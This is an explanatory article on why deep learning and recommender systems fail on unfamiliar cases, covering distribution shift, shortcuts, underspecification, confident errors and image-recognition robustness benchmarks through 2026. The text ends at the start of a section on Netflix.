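# Why deep learning systems fail on unfamiliar cases, and what this does to consumer products

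## How learned recommenders work and why unfamiliar cases cause errors

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To filter spam, a programmer could write rules by hand, such as a list of suspicious words. With machine learning, she instead collects messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and runs a procedure that searches for a rule that fits them. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks, which are formulas with many layers and sometimes billions of adjustable numbers. Today's image recognition, machine translation and AI assistants use it. Recommender systems, which pick the posts, films, groceries or songs a person sees, also use deep learning, usually combined with older statistical models and hand-written rules.

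All these kinds of systems can do very well on cases like the examples they learned from and badly on others, and they make some errors no person would. Most of the reasons were known before deep learning. Much of the theory comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1954 about parole boards and psychiatric clinics.

### Fitting a model to examples

Suppose a video service wants to predict whether a viewer will click on a video. It has one example for each time it showed a viewer a video. Each example has an input x, which is everything the service recorded about the viewer and the video, and an outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. *Scoring*, a page from Google's course on recommenders, lists typical inputs for YouTube: the viewer's watch history, language and country, the time, and the video's title and tags. The model is a formula that turns x into a predicted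 probability p of a click. To train it, the service starts with arbitrary values for the formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters. It then measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps many times.

A common measure of prediction error is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a click and y is 1 if the click comes and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 0.8 gives an error of 0.04 if the click comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. If a share q of the occasions with identical recorded inputs ended in a click, the average error for that group is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so the best prediction is the past click rate. Recht (2025) goes through this derivation in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* and shows that, whatever the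 scoring method, the best prediction for a group depends only on how often the outcome occurred in that group. In practice few inputs repeat exactly, so a model also has to estimate outcomes for inputs that fall between its examples, and many errors arise when it does.

The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in the training examples. To check a model, developers normally set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part they held back. This is a fair test only of the model's overall performance on future data from the same distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the test as a kind of contract about that performance.

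### From a catalogue to a feed

A recommender picks a handful of items from an enormous stock, and running a computationally intensive model on every item would take far too long. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual design, based on company posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automatic filters first remove banned material. A quick, rough model then cuts the remainder to about 500 candidates, though on services built around following people, this step mostly gathers new posts from the accounts a user follows. A slower, better model scores the candidates, and the system sorts them by score. A last step rearranges the list, for instance to stop one infuriating political story from filling the top. According to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, YouTube's candidate search narrows billions of videos to hundreds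 or thousands, and the scoring stage in such a system picks about ten to display.

The scoring step decides most of what people see. For each candidate, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula then adds up the probabilities, each with its own weight. With invented weights it might be:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) − 50 × P(asks to see fewer such posts)

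A holiday photograph with probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001 scores 0.25. A provocative political post with probabilities of 0.05, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.004 scores 0.35 and ranks above the photograph, although users are half as likely to like it and four times as likely to ask for less of its kind. If the penalty for those requests doubles from 50 to 100, the photograph scores 0.20 and the political post 0.15, so the photograph ranks higher without any retraining.

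The probabilities are learned from data, but the weights depend on how much a company thinks a like or a comment is worth. Thorburn and colleagues report that companies revise the weights when circumstances change. For example, a bigger "like" button attracts more casual likes, which makes each one a poorer sign of value. Some companies let an algorithm choose the weights to raise a single figure, such as the share of users who keep coming back. X has published ranking code with positive weights for welcome actions and negative weights for signs of rejection, although the documentation leaves out the values, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Newer designs may replace the fixed sum with a neural network that produces the score directly. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that these designs also rely on human judgement, because the platform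 first assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and trains the network on those values.

The records themselves are somewhat biased. People click less on items low on the screen, so Google advises scoring every candidate as if it were in the top position. People can respond only to items that a recommender has shown them, so each model also affects the data that will train the next.

### When the mix of cases changes

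P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how often each outcome follows a given input. A distribution shift occurs when either differs between the training data and the cases a model handles in use.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for each input, P(y|x), stays the same. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery gave the example of a model trained on street scenes in Cambridge that starts to fail when there is snow on the ground, even though pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians. In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. For example, the search query "prime minister" calls for one person's page before an election and another's afterwards. Machine-learning theory usually starts by assuming that training data and live data match, which Beery said "is never true in the real world."

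Covariate shift can do a lot of damage to a model that has not changed at all. Imagine one that is right on 95% of common cases and 20% of rare ones, with rare cases making up 2% of the total. Its accuracy is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20% = 93.5%.

Let the rare cases grow to 40% of the total, and it becomes

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20% = 65%.

The model still gives the same answer to every input as before. Only the proportions in the average have moved.

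The same arithmetic shows why a competent team might have left the weak spot alone. Before the shift, raising accuracy on rare cases from 20% to 80% would have raised overall accuracy only from 93.5% to 94.7%, and the team could have gained about as much by improving slightly on the common cases. After the shift, the same work would have raised overall accuracy by 24 percentage points.

Recht writes the average score as a sum over every kind of case, multiplying each kind's share of the total by the average score within it. A kind of case that never appears in the data has a share of zero, so the model's answers there have no effect on the average. Good average accuracy therefore guarantees nothing where training data are absent. Testing on held-out cases doesn't help, because they come from the same dataset.

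Deep learning systems don't always fail on unfamiliar inputs, even though nothing guarantees that they will work. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested several models on increasingly unfamiliar inputs and found that performance declined gradually, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. Lohn disputed both parts of the usual view that AI works very well up to some boundary and collapses beyond it. Even on familiar inputs, the best image classifiers of the time failed more than once in a hundred uses, which is far too often for an aircraft or a car's brakes.

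Technology companies deal with slow shifts by constantly retraining their models, and their engineers call an outdated model "stale". Other fields update their models less often. Recht notes that medical risk scores can go unrevised for decades, although they lose their value within years.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Even with plenty of examples, a model can fail on unfamiliar cases because it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily this happens, using a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same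 layout. When the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing, because it had been sorting by position. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures perfectly, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in the examples favoured shape over the other two.

The review by Geirhos and colleagues includes less artificial cases. One network recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network could identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and was often right when it guessed from how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues thought larger datasets had not solved the problem by 2020, because cows appear on grass in large photo collections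 too.

Some shortcuts are the best rule for the data. Doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around a skin lesion that they suspect is cancerous, and their suspicion may rest on things that the photograph doesn't show. A model that uses the ink will therefore beat one that uses only the skin, but it loses that advantage on patients no doctor has marked yet. In the stars and moons example, by contrast, the intended rule would have scored just as high as the shortcut, so the test gave no reason to pick one over the other.

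D'Amour and colleagues call this second situation underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on the usual test. Their first example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass the disease on and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. An illness with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits them as well as one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, because both grow at 0.2 a day. But under the standard equations, the ten-day illness peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the two-day illness with under 5%. In the researchers' simulations, the result depended on the arbitrary value from which the fitting started.

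Neural networks have far more than two parameters. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with the same design and data, varying only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the starting parameters, among other things. The copies performed almost identically on ImageNet, the field's best-known test of photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

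In a medical example closer to a product, they trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only random settings, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions whose stated probabilities matched the true rates almost equally well on the four familiar cameras gave clearly different results on the fifth. Developers intend such systems for places with few eye doctors, where they can't be sure which camera a clinic has.

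Simpler models can have the same problem. The same team built 1,000 versions of a linear formula that predicts eye pressure from genes. They performed about equally well on the mostly British population that supplied the data, but their performance varied widely on people outside it. The researchers recommend writing down what a model must be able to do in use and testing for that directly. A company that compares two candidate models only on held-out data may in effect be choosing between them at random.

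### Confident errors

Most image classifiers have no way to report that an image is unfamiliar, as a person usually would. The network computes a raw score for each category on its list, and a final step converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Unless the designers have added a "none of these" category, the listed categories share the full 100% even when the image fits none of them.

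The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. With two categories, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. In many common designs, the scores keep growing linearly as an input moves away from the training examples, so the model can be more confident about a very odd input than about any normal one. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that networks labelled "guitar" with high certainty, and note that images given this label include white noise, cats and food. Beery showed her students a 3D-printed turtle that most classifiers confidently label a rifle. The turtle's surface was designed to cause this error, so we can learn little from it about how often classifiers get ordinary photographs wrong. But it does show that a high percentage is poor evidence that an input resembles the training examples.

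Recommenders have a similar problem because sorting always puts some item first. The user sees that item in the same spot on the screen whether the estimate used to rank it is based on a million similar viewers or none.

Engineers can partly address this problem by training several networks with different random seeds and averaging their predictions. This lowers the stated confidence where the networks disagree, which helps identify unfamiliar inputs. Lohn points out that any such alarm signals that an input is unusual but gives little idea of what the model will do with it. An alarm is therefore most useful when there is a safe fallback, such as a driver who can take the wheel.

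### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of what a person can add to a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula based on his record predicts that he will probably go this Friday. But Glotz has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. Anyone who has heard about the injury will put his chances near zero, even without data on how often professors with broken legs go to the cinema.

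Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, supports formulas over human judgement, though people often use this story to argue the opposite. He collected studies in which a formula and experts had predicted the same outcomes from the same information, and the formula was seldom worse and often much better.

The earliest was from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. In Recht's account, Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and scored him one point for each fact in his favour. He then compared the score with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists on the records of 1,000 men. When predicting that a man would keep his parole, the psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of the time, and the score was right about 86% of the time. When predicting that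 a man would break it, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the score was right 51% of the time. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

Later reviews found similar results. Recht cites one from 2000 that covered 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. The formula was better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons found formulas better in 52% and experts better in 10%.

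People notice broken legs but can still predict less accurately than the formula, mostly because broken legs are rare and hunches are common. Suppose the formula predicts on each of 200 Fridays that Glotz will go out, and it is right on 180. A friend who hears about his broken leg correctly overrules it on one Friday. She also overrules it on 20 other Fridays because she has a feeling that he will stay at home (he looked tired, it was raining), and she is right on 6 of those and wrong on 14. She ends up with 173 correct predictions against the formula's 180. For a yes-or-no question, overriding the formula improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Meehl demanded that experts' predictions be counted in the very cases they feel sure are special.

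Recht thinks the rules of the contest between expert and formula nearly guarantee that the formula wins. If both get the same data, choose from a short list of outcomes and are judged by their average score, the past rate is very nearly the best answer by definition. He adds that neither can predict well if new cases behave quite differently from all past ones. He also objects to judging by the average alone, since a patient or a prisoner cares about their own case.

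Predicting clicks fits Meehl's conditions almost perfectly. The outcome is yes or no, the inputs are already in a database, and the company counts millions of successes. An editor who tried to predict every case herself would probably do worse than the formula. Her best chance of beating it is in cases where she knows a decisive fact that the database lacks.

### Three causes of failure

Glotz's broken leg is a missing input, a fact that decides the case but that the model never receives. Distribution shift is a separate cause of error and needs a different repair. If a model does poorly on snowy streets because its training data included few of them, adding more pictures of snow should help. More records of Glotz's Fridays would only establish more precisely that he goes 90% of the time, because the formula's inputs are the same on the Friday with the broken leg as on the others. Somebody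 has to supply the fact. Even that may not be enough, because a new entry for broken legs would be blank in nearly all the old records, leaving the model with hardly any examples to learn from.

The two can be hard to tell apart. If an unrecorded factor becomes more common, the same recorded inputs start to lead to different outcomes, which looks like concept shift in the data.

A model may also have plenty of relevant examples and every fact it needs, predict correctly, and still serve people badly. This happens when it is trained to raise a measurable quantity, such as clicks, that differs from what the user wants, and predicting that quantity more accurately would not fix the problem. Google's course compares machine learning to a "mischievous genie" that grants the wish exactly as worded. Training a model to raise clicks brings clickbait, and training it to raise viewing time can bring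 videos that go on too long. Moehring and colleagues distinguish engagement, which covers everything from an idle tap to a long comment, from long-term user value, meaning what people would choose on reflection. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, writing in 2018 that posts close to breaking the site's rules draw more engagement even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree because ranking by engagement also rewards people for writing such posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm had picked for them.

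One failure can have several of these causes. Suppose a cinema chain's app sends Professor Glotz a discount for Friday night while he has a broken leg. The app is missing an input because it has no information about his leg. If an icy January has left a tenth of the town with broken legs, there is also a distribution shift, because attendance rates from mild winters no longer hold. And if the engineers trained the app to get taps on its notifications, when the chain and its customers wanted evenings at the cinema, it also has the wrong target. People stuck at home with a broken leg may tap on many notifications, so the app's January figures could look excellent even if those people never go to the cinema.

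## Image recognition tested on unfamiliar photographs

Image recognition is useful for measuring how unfamiliar cases affect a deep network, because researchers can change the photographs, keep the task the same and count the errors, and people can take the same test. In the 2010s the usual test was ImageNet, a collection with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2019 the best networks did better than people on it by some measures.

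### A second set of ImageNet photographs

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether those scores would hold on new photographs of the same kind. The researchers repeated the original style of search on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet, and kept to pictures uploaded in about the same years. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and the definition of a category, and selected the pictures that belonged to it. The team ran dozens of models from the previous decade on the resulting 10,000 test images.

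Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures than on the old ones. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, fell from 56.5% to 44%. On a more lenient score, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among a model's top five guesses, the best model of 2018 did about as well on the new pictures as the winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had done on the old ones.

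Bad luck in the draw can't explain this, since with 10,000 images it would move a score by only about a point either way. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent years picking whatever did best on the same old test images, and had ended up with models tuned to those images. In that case the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures. But the ranking hardly changed, and the scores followed a line:

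new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On the fitted line, a model that scores 70% on the old test scores 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% scores 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still account for an equal part of every model's drop.

The researchers think the most likely cause is a small distribution shift introduced by the workers' choices. In the main new set, an average of 73% of workers had selected each picture, close to the 71% for the original test. The team also built a set from pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the models scored only 3 points lower on it than on the original test. On a set made of the ten most-selected pictures in each category, they scored 2 points higher than on the original. All three sets came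 from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the researchers had removed wrong labels by hand. Average accuracy still varied by 14 points across the sets, about as much as the difference between the best and worst networks since AlexNet.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the scores fell so regularly, though they don't claim it is the true explanation. Give each network a skill s and each picture a difficulty τ, and suppose the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on the whole test is

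Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Harder pictures raise μ for every network, so the ranking stays the same. The formula fits the results surprisingly well even if we set σ to zero, which makes all pictures in a test equally hard. The best model's 83% then corresponds to s − μ = 0.95, and AlexNet's 56.5% to 0.16. If μ rises by 0.33, the formula predicts 73% for the best model and 43% for AlexNet. The measured figures were 72% and 44%.

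The new pictures don't seem to be harder for people. The team had also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller images. People did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for models. Later experiments showed the same for ImageNet.

### Chairs on their backs

The new test still consisted of photographs people had chosen to post on Flickr, where chairs mostly stand upright in tidy rooms. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes in ways few people would choose. An app randomly picked one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then drew a box on the phone's screen to show how to line up the object. A worker might have to lay a chair on its back in the bathroom and photograph it from above.

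The random assignment serves the same purpose as in a medical trial. If teapots appear in kitchens no more often than in bedrooms, a network can't use the kitchen as a shortcut for recognising a teapot. Barbu and colleagues threw out about half of the pictures, often because workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object. They kept 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which matched ImageNet categories.

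On the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 did 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet's photographs. Newer networks did better than older ones on both tests, but the gap stayed large. This is a fairly pure case of covariate shift, because turning a chair on its back changes the picture but not the correct label. In other respects ObjectNet's pictures were easier than ImageNet's, with the object near the centre and little in front of it. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that people also find a small share of them difficult.

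The figure of 40% to 45% may overstate the effect of odd angles and rooms. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that the drop might be explained entirely by the networks having learned from pictures of single objects and then being tested on whole scenes. It proposes drawing a box around each object and giving the network only what is inside. Questionable labels are another possible cause, but Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an analysis that allowed for these and still found a substantial drop.

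### Effective robustness

On both tests, networks that did better on familiar photographs also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones. Taori and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 204 ImageNet models and pointed out that it makes models hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 80% on the familiar test and 75% on the unfamiliar one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the unfamiliar photographs, but its score drops by 14 points, while A's drops by only 5.

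To separate the two effects, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the familiar test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar one, and β(x) is the unfamiliar accuracy we would expect from an ordinary model that scores x on the familiar test. To find β, they took 78 models with no special training for robustness and fitted a line through their pairs of scores. They stretched the scale near 0% and 100% first, but in the middle range the simple line for the rebuilt ImageNet test will do. It predicts 63% for a model that scores 75% on the old test. If the model gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points. If it gets 63%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it may be the most accurate model on the market.

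A method can raise ρ without making a network more accurate on harder images. Training networks on pictures that an attacker has subtly altered makes them harder to fool on purpose. When Taori and colleagues tested such networks on neighbouring frames of a video, ρ averaged 6.7 points. But for one common network design, accuracy on the hardest frames was 8.5 points lower than without this training. The drop from easy to hard frames had shrunk mostly because the networks had become worse at the easy ones.

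The collection included 86 models with some technique meant to make them robust. Most of the techniques didn't help with ordinary photographs from a new source, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. Training on larger and more varied data was the only technique that helped on several tests, and the gains were small, at most about 2 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test and similar ones. More data didn't always help. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other −0.2.

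### Why CLIP beat the trend

The first large exception was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that appeared beside them. Training adjusts an image network and a text network so that they produce similar internal codes for a picture and its own caption, and different codes for a picture and a caption from another image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's code with the codes for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a teapot", and picks the phrase with the closest code.

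Ordinary ImageNet models lost about 12 points on the rebuilt test, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP models also held up better on ObjectNet, on black-and-white sketches and on paintings of ImageNet objects. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP differed from earlier models in the number and kind of training images, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases at test time and the matching procedure, and any of these differences could have been responsible.

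Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation for effective robustness. Training on a random half of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy, but the model moves down along the trend line, so its effective robustness stays the same.

The effect of captions was harder to test because no dataset had both reliable labels and natural captions. Fang and colleagues built one by tracing 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovering their titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one model on the pictures and captions by CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both models fell roughly on the usual trend line. They then took 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, searched the text for category names, and trained a model using only the pictures and those names as labels, with no language model. It did about as well as a model trained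 on the same pictures by CLIP's method. In further experiments, the test-time phrases and the matching procedure made little difference.

The remaining explanation was the kind of images used. Captions had helped only indirectly, by letting OpenAI use a huge variety of pictures without paying anyone to label them consistently.

The experiments with recovered captions are limited because the best CLIP-style model trained on them got only 31.5% on ImageNet, and a cause with no visible effect at that accuracy might matter in a much better model. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. It is also hard to explain by data alone why the two networks that learned from the same Google images ended up on opposite sides of the trend. Still, Fang and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found large gains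 only when the pictures changed, which is better evidence than a comparison of finished products could give.

### Four tests from 2026

Many current vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, contain an image network of CLIP's type. It is harder to say what is unfamiliar to them, because most companies don't publish the training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) count an object as out of distribution if it has little to do with the rest of the scene or appears in an unusual form. To find such objects, they ran CLIP-type models over a public collection of labelled pictures and selected the objects that the models matched poorly with their names. People then checked the selection. The test has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, including 18,000 hard ones that the models agreed in flagging.

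Ten vision-language models did notably worse on these items than on ordinary ones, although the categories were common. Part of this drop was to be expected because the items were chosen based on other models' weaknesses, but the result does show that very different models share weaknesses.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models on familiar pictures distorted in 133 ways, varying in kind and degree. The models came from four families and had up to 30 billion parameters. On a set of fairly easy multiple-choice questions about pictures, the nine main models scored 85% to 91% with clean images and 44 to 51 points lower with no image.

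How bad a picture looked to a person poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Strong dimming lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the image caused the largest drops, up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of the 42 strongest distortions did. Most mild distortions lowered accuracy by a point or less, so an average over all of them would hide the few that matter. The larger models were not consistently more robust than the smaller ones. As Taori and colleagues had found, a model's performance on artificially distorted images only weakly predicts how it handles new photographs, but blurred and resized pictures are common enough in consumer apps for these results to matter.

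Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 models, mostly CLIP and its relatives. They used three kinds of misleading picture:

- objects with the wrong name stuck on them, such as a cat with a label reading "dog"
- ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 real photographs that an older network had misclassified and that people get right about 90% of the time
- generated pictures of animals, from prompts that the researchers had bred over eight generations to cause errors ("two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day")

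CLIP models classified 38% of the generated animals correctly. Versions of CLIP with extra training to resist deliberate tampering did worse than plain CLIP on the real photographs, scoring 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on the objects with false labels. SigLIP2, a newer family of models that Google trained on different data with a different procedure, did best in nearly every test. The comparison with people on ImageNet-A is a little unfair, because the photographs were chosen from those a network had misclassified, and no one removed the ones that people had misclassified.

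The fourth test, published in November, was Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, which looked for pictures that are odd but still plausible. A language model edits a plain caption, a second program discards edits that read like nonsense, an image generator draws pictures from the remaining captions, and an object detector discards pictures in which it can't find the labelled object. From the remaining pictures, the system keeps the one that an old classifier handles worst and edits its caption again. After three rounds, "a photo of a dragonfly" had become a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, with tiny planets orbiting the dragonfly.

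On pictures generated from edited captions, accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and by about 23% for vision-language models answering questions. The classifiers included CLIP and SigLIP as well as networks trained only on ImageNet. Four of them averaged 77% accuracy after one edit, 50% after two and 24% after three. Pictures generated from the unedited captions lowered accuracy by no more than about a point, so the edits caused the drop. Some edits caused errors in nearly all the models. Adding a hot-air balloon lowered accuracy by 12 points for three models that had not been used to choose the pictures.

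These falls are probably overstated, though. Seven people looked at 699 of the pictures and said whether the labelled object was there. They could not find it in 79 of the pictures the detector had passed, or about one in six. A picture labelled "dragonfly" with no dragonfly in it is very hard to classify correctly, so a procedure that keeps the hardest picture is likely to keep more of these mistakes. The people only checked labels and did not take the test under the same conditions as the models, so we don't know what a person would have scored.

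### Easy questions for the best models

All four of these tests used entirely or largely models well behind the best of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including the strongest on sale. Its 544 questions look trivial. One shows a table of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. About 58% of the questions come with a picture.

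The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change a name, an order or a visual detail. The researchers asked every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, sixteen correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%.

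This is a severe measure. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. For c = 5, that is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right scores 33% for that family.

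How far a score falls also depends on whether errors are scattered across many questions or concentrated in a few. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong. If those errors had been spread at random over all questions and tries, it would have answered a question correctly sixteen times in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because it got nearly all questions right every time and a few wrong every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed. Constant failures are easier for a product team to find than occasional ones.

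Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and they were right 90.8% of the time on those in the final test. So on a single try the best models beat the average person. However, the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions affected both figures. They kept a question only if at least one model from the spring of 2026 had failed it and at least three of the four people had solved it. The first filter lowers the models' scores and the second raises people's. Before the second filter, people had scored 80%. Nobody asked people the same question several times, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

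People and models differ more in the kinds of error they make than in the total number. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often the position, direction or number of objects. People did best on visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models showed the reverse pattern. Longer reasoning helped models much more with arithmetic than with vision. Switching from short to long reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the consistency measure from 55% to 97.5% for mathematical questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

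Selecting questions that a model fails also affects how other models score. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than the one used to pick the photographs scored close to chance, while scores rose sharply for any network a little better than it. A low score on such a test may reflect the selection as much as the model. In Humanity's First Exam, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their failures were not used in the initial selection. However, the researchers did use answers from tested models to help decide which questions to drop later. The questions also cover known weak spots, so error rates on everyday requests may be much lower.

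### Better generalisation or wider coverage

Between 2012 and 2026, networks went from failing on chairs in odd positions to beating the average person on questions chosen to make models fail. They may now generalise better, meaning that what they learn carries over to pictures unlike their training examples. Or the training data may have grown so broad that few pictures are unfamiliar. Under either explanation, networks should score well on any test that resembles something on the web. Only the first gives reason to expect high scores on kinds of pictures nobody has ever posted, such as those of a new product or from a new camera released next year.

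There are two possible explanations for why varied training data made CLIP robust. Variety might teach a network what a teapot looks like in general, or the data might simply contain sketches of teapots much like those in the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation by removing every training image that was closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's own images are, then training again. The new models lost little accuracy and stayed far more robust than ImageNet models with similar scores, so near-copies of the test pictures can't be the main reason for CLIP's success.

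This supports better generalisation, though the experiment removed only the closest matches. Many sketches that looked less like the test sketches stayed in the training data. A stricter version would retrain the network without any sketches, or without any photographs of furniture lying on its side. If accuracy on sketches then fell sharply, coverage would be the better explanation, but if the network kept most of its accuracy, it would have learned something about shapes that doesn't depend on having seen them drawn.

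Outsiders can't run that experiment on commercial models because they lack the data and computing power, but they can make new pictures and keep them secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back 432. If future models improve much faster on the public questions than on the secret ones, their training data probably include the public ones. Equal progress on both would be harder to interpret, because a company could raise both scores by training on thousands of home-made pictures of mugs and neon signs, without seeing the test.

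A model that couldn't count partly hidden objects should fail all four questions in a family about counting them. But in most of the families where one of the 12 best models made any error, it made errors on only one question and got the other three right on every try. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which got 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together got 11 wrong answers. The researchers had checked the failed question by hand and found nothing ambiguous in it. This suggests that the models mostly have the skill but fail on particular pictures for reasons that a person looking at the four questions can't see.

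## Netflix: success on past data and results in live use

Unlike the correct labels for photographs, the data used to train a recommender depend on earlier models, because they record what people did with the items those models showed them. A new model can therefore fit the data very well and still do badly once it picks the items itself. Netflix ran into this problem when it tried deep learning, as several of its engineers recount in *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021).

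### Where deep networks helped

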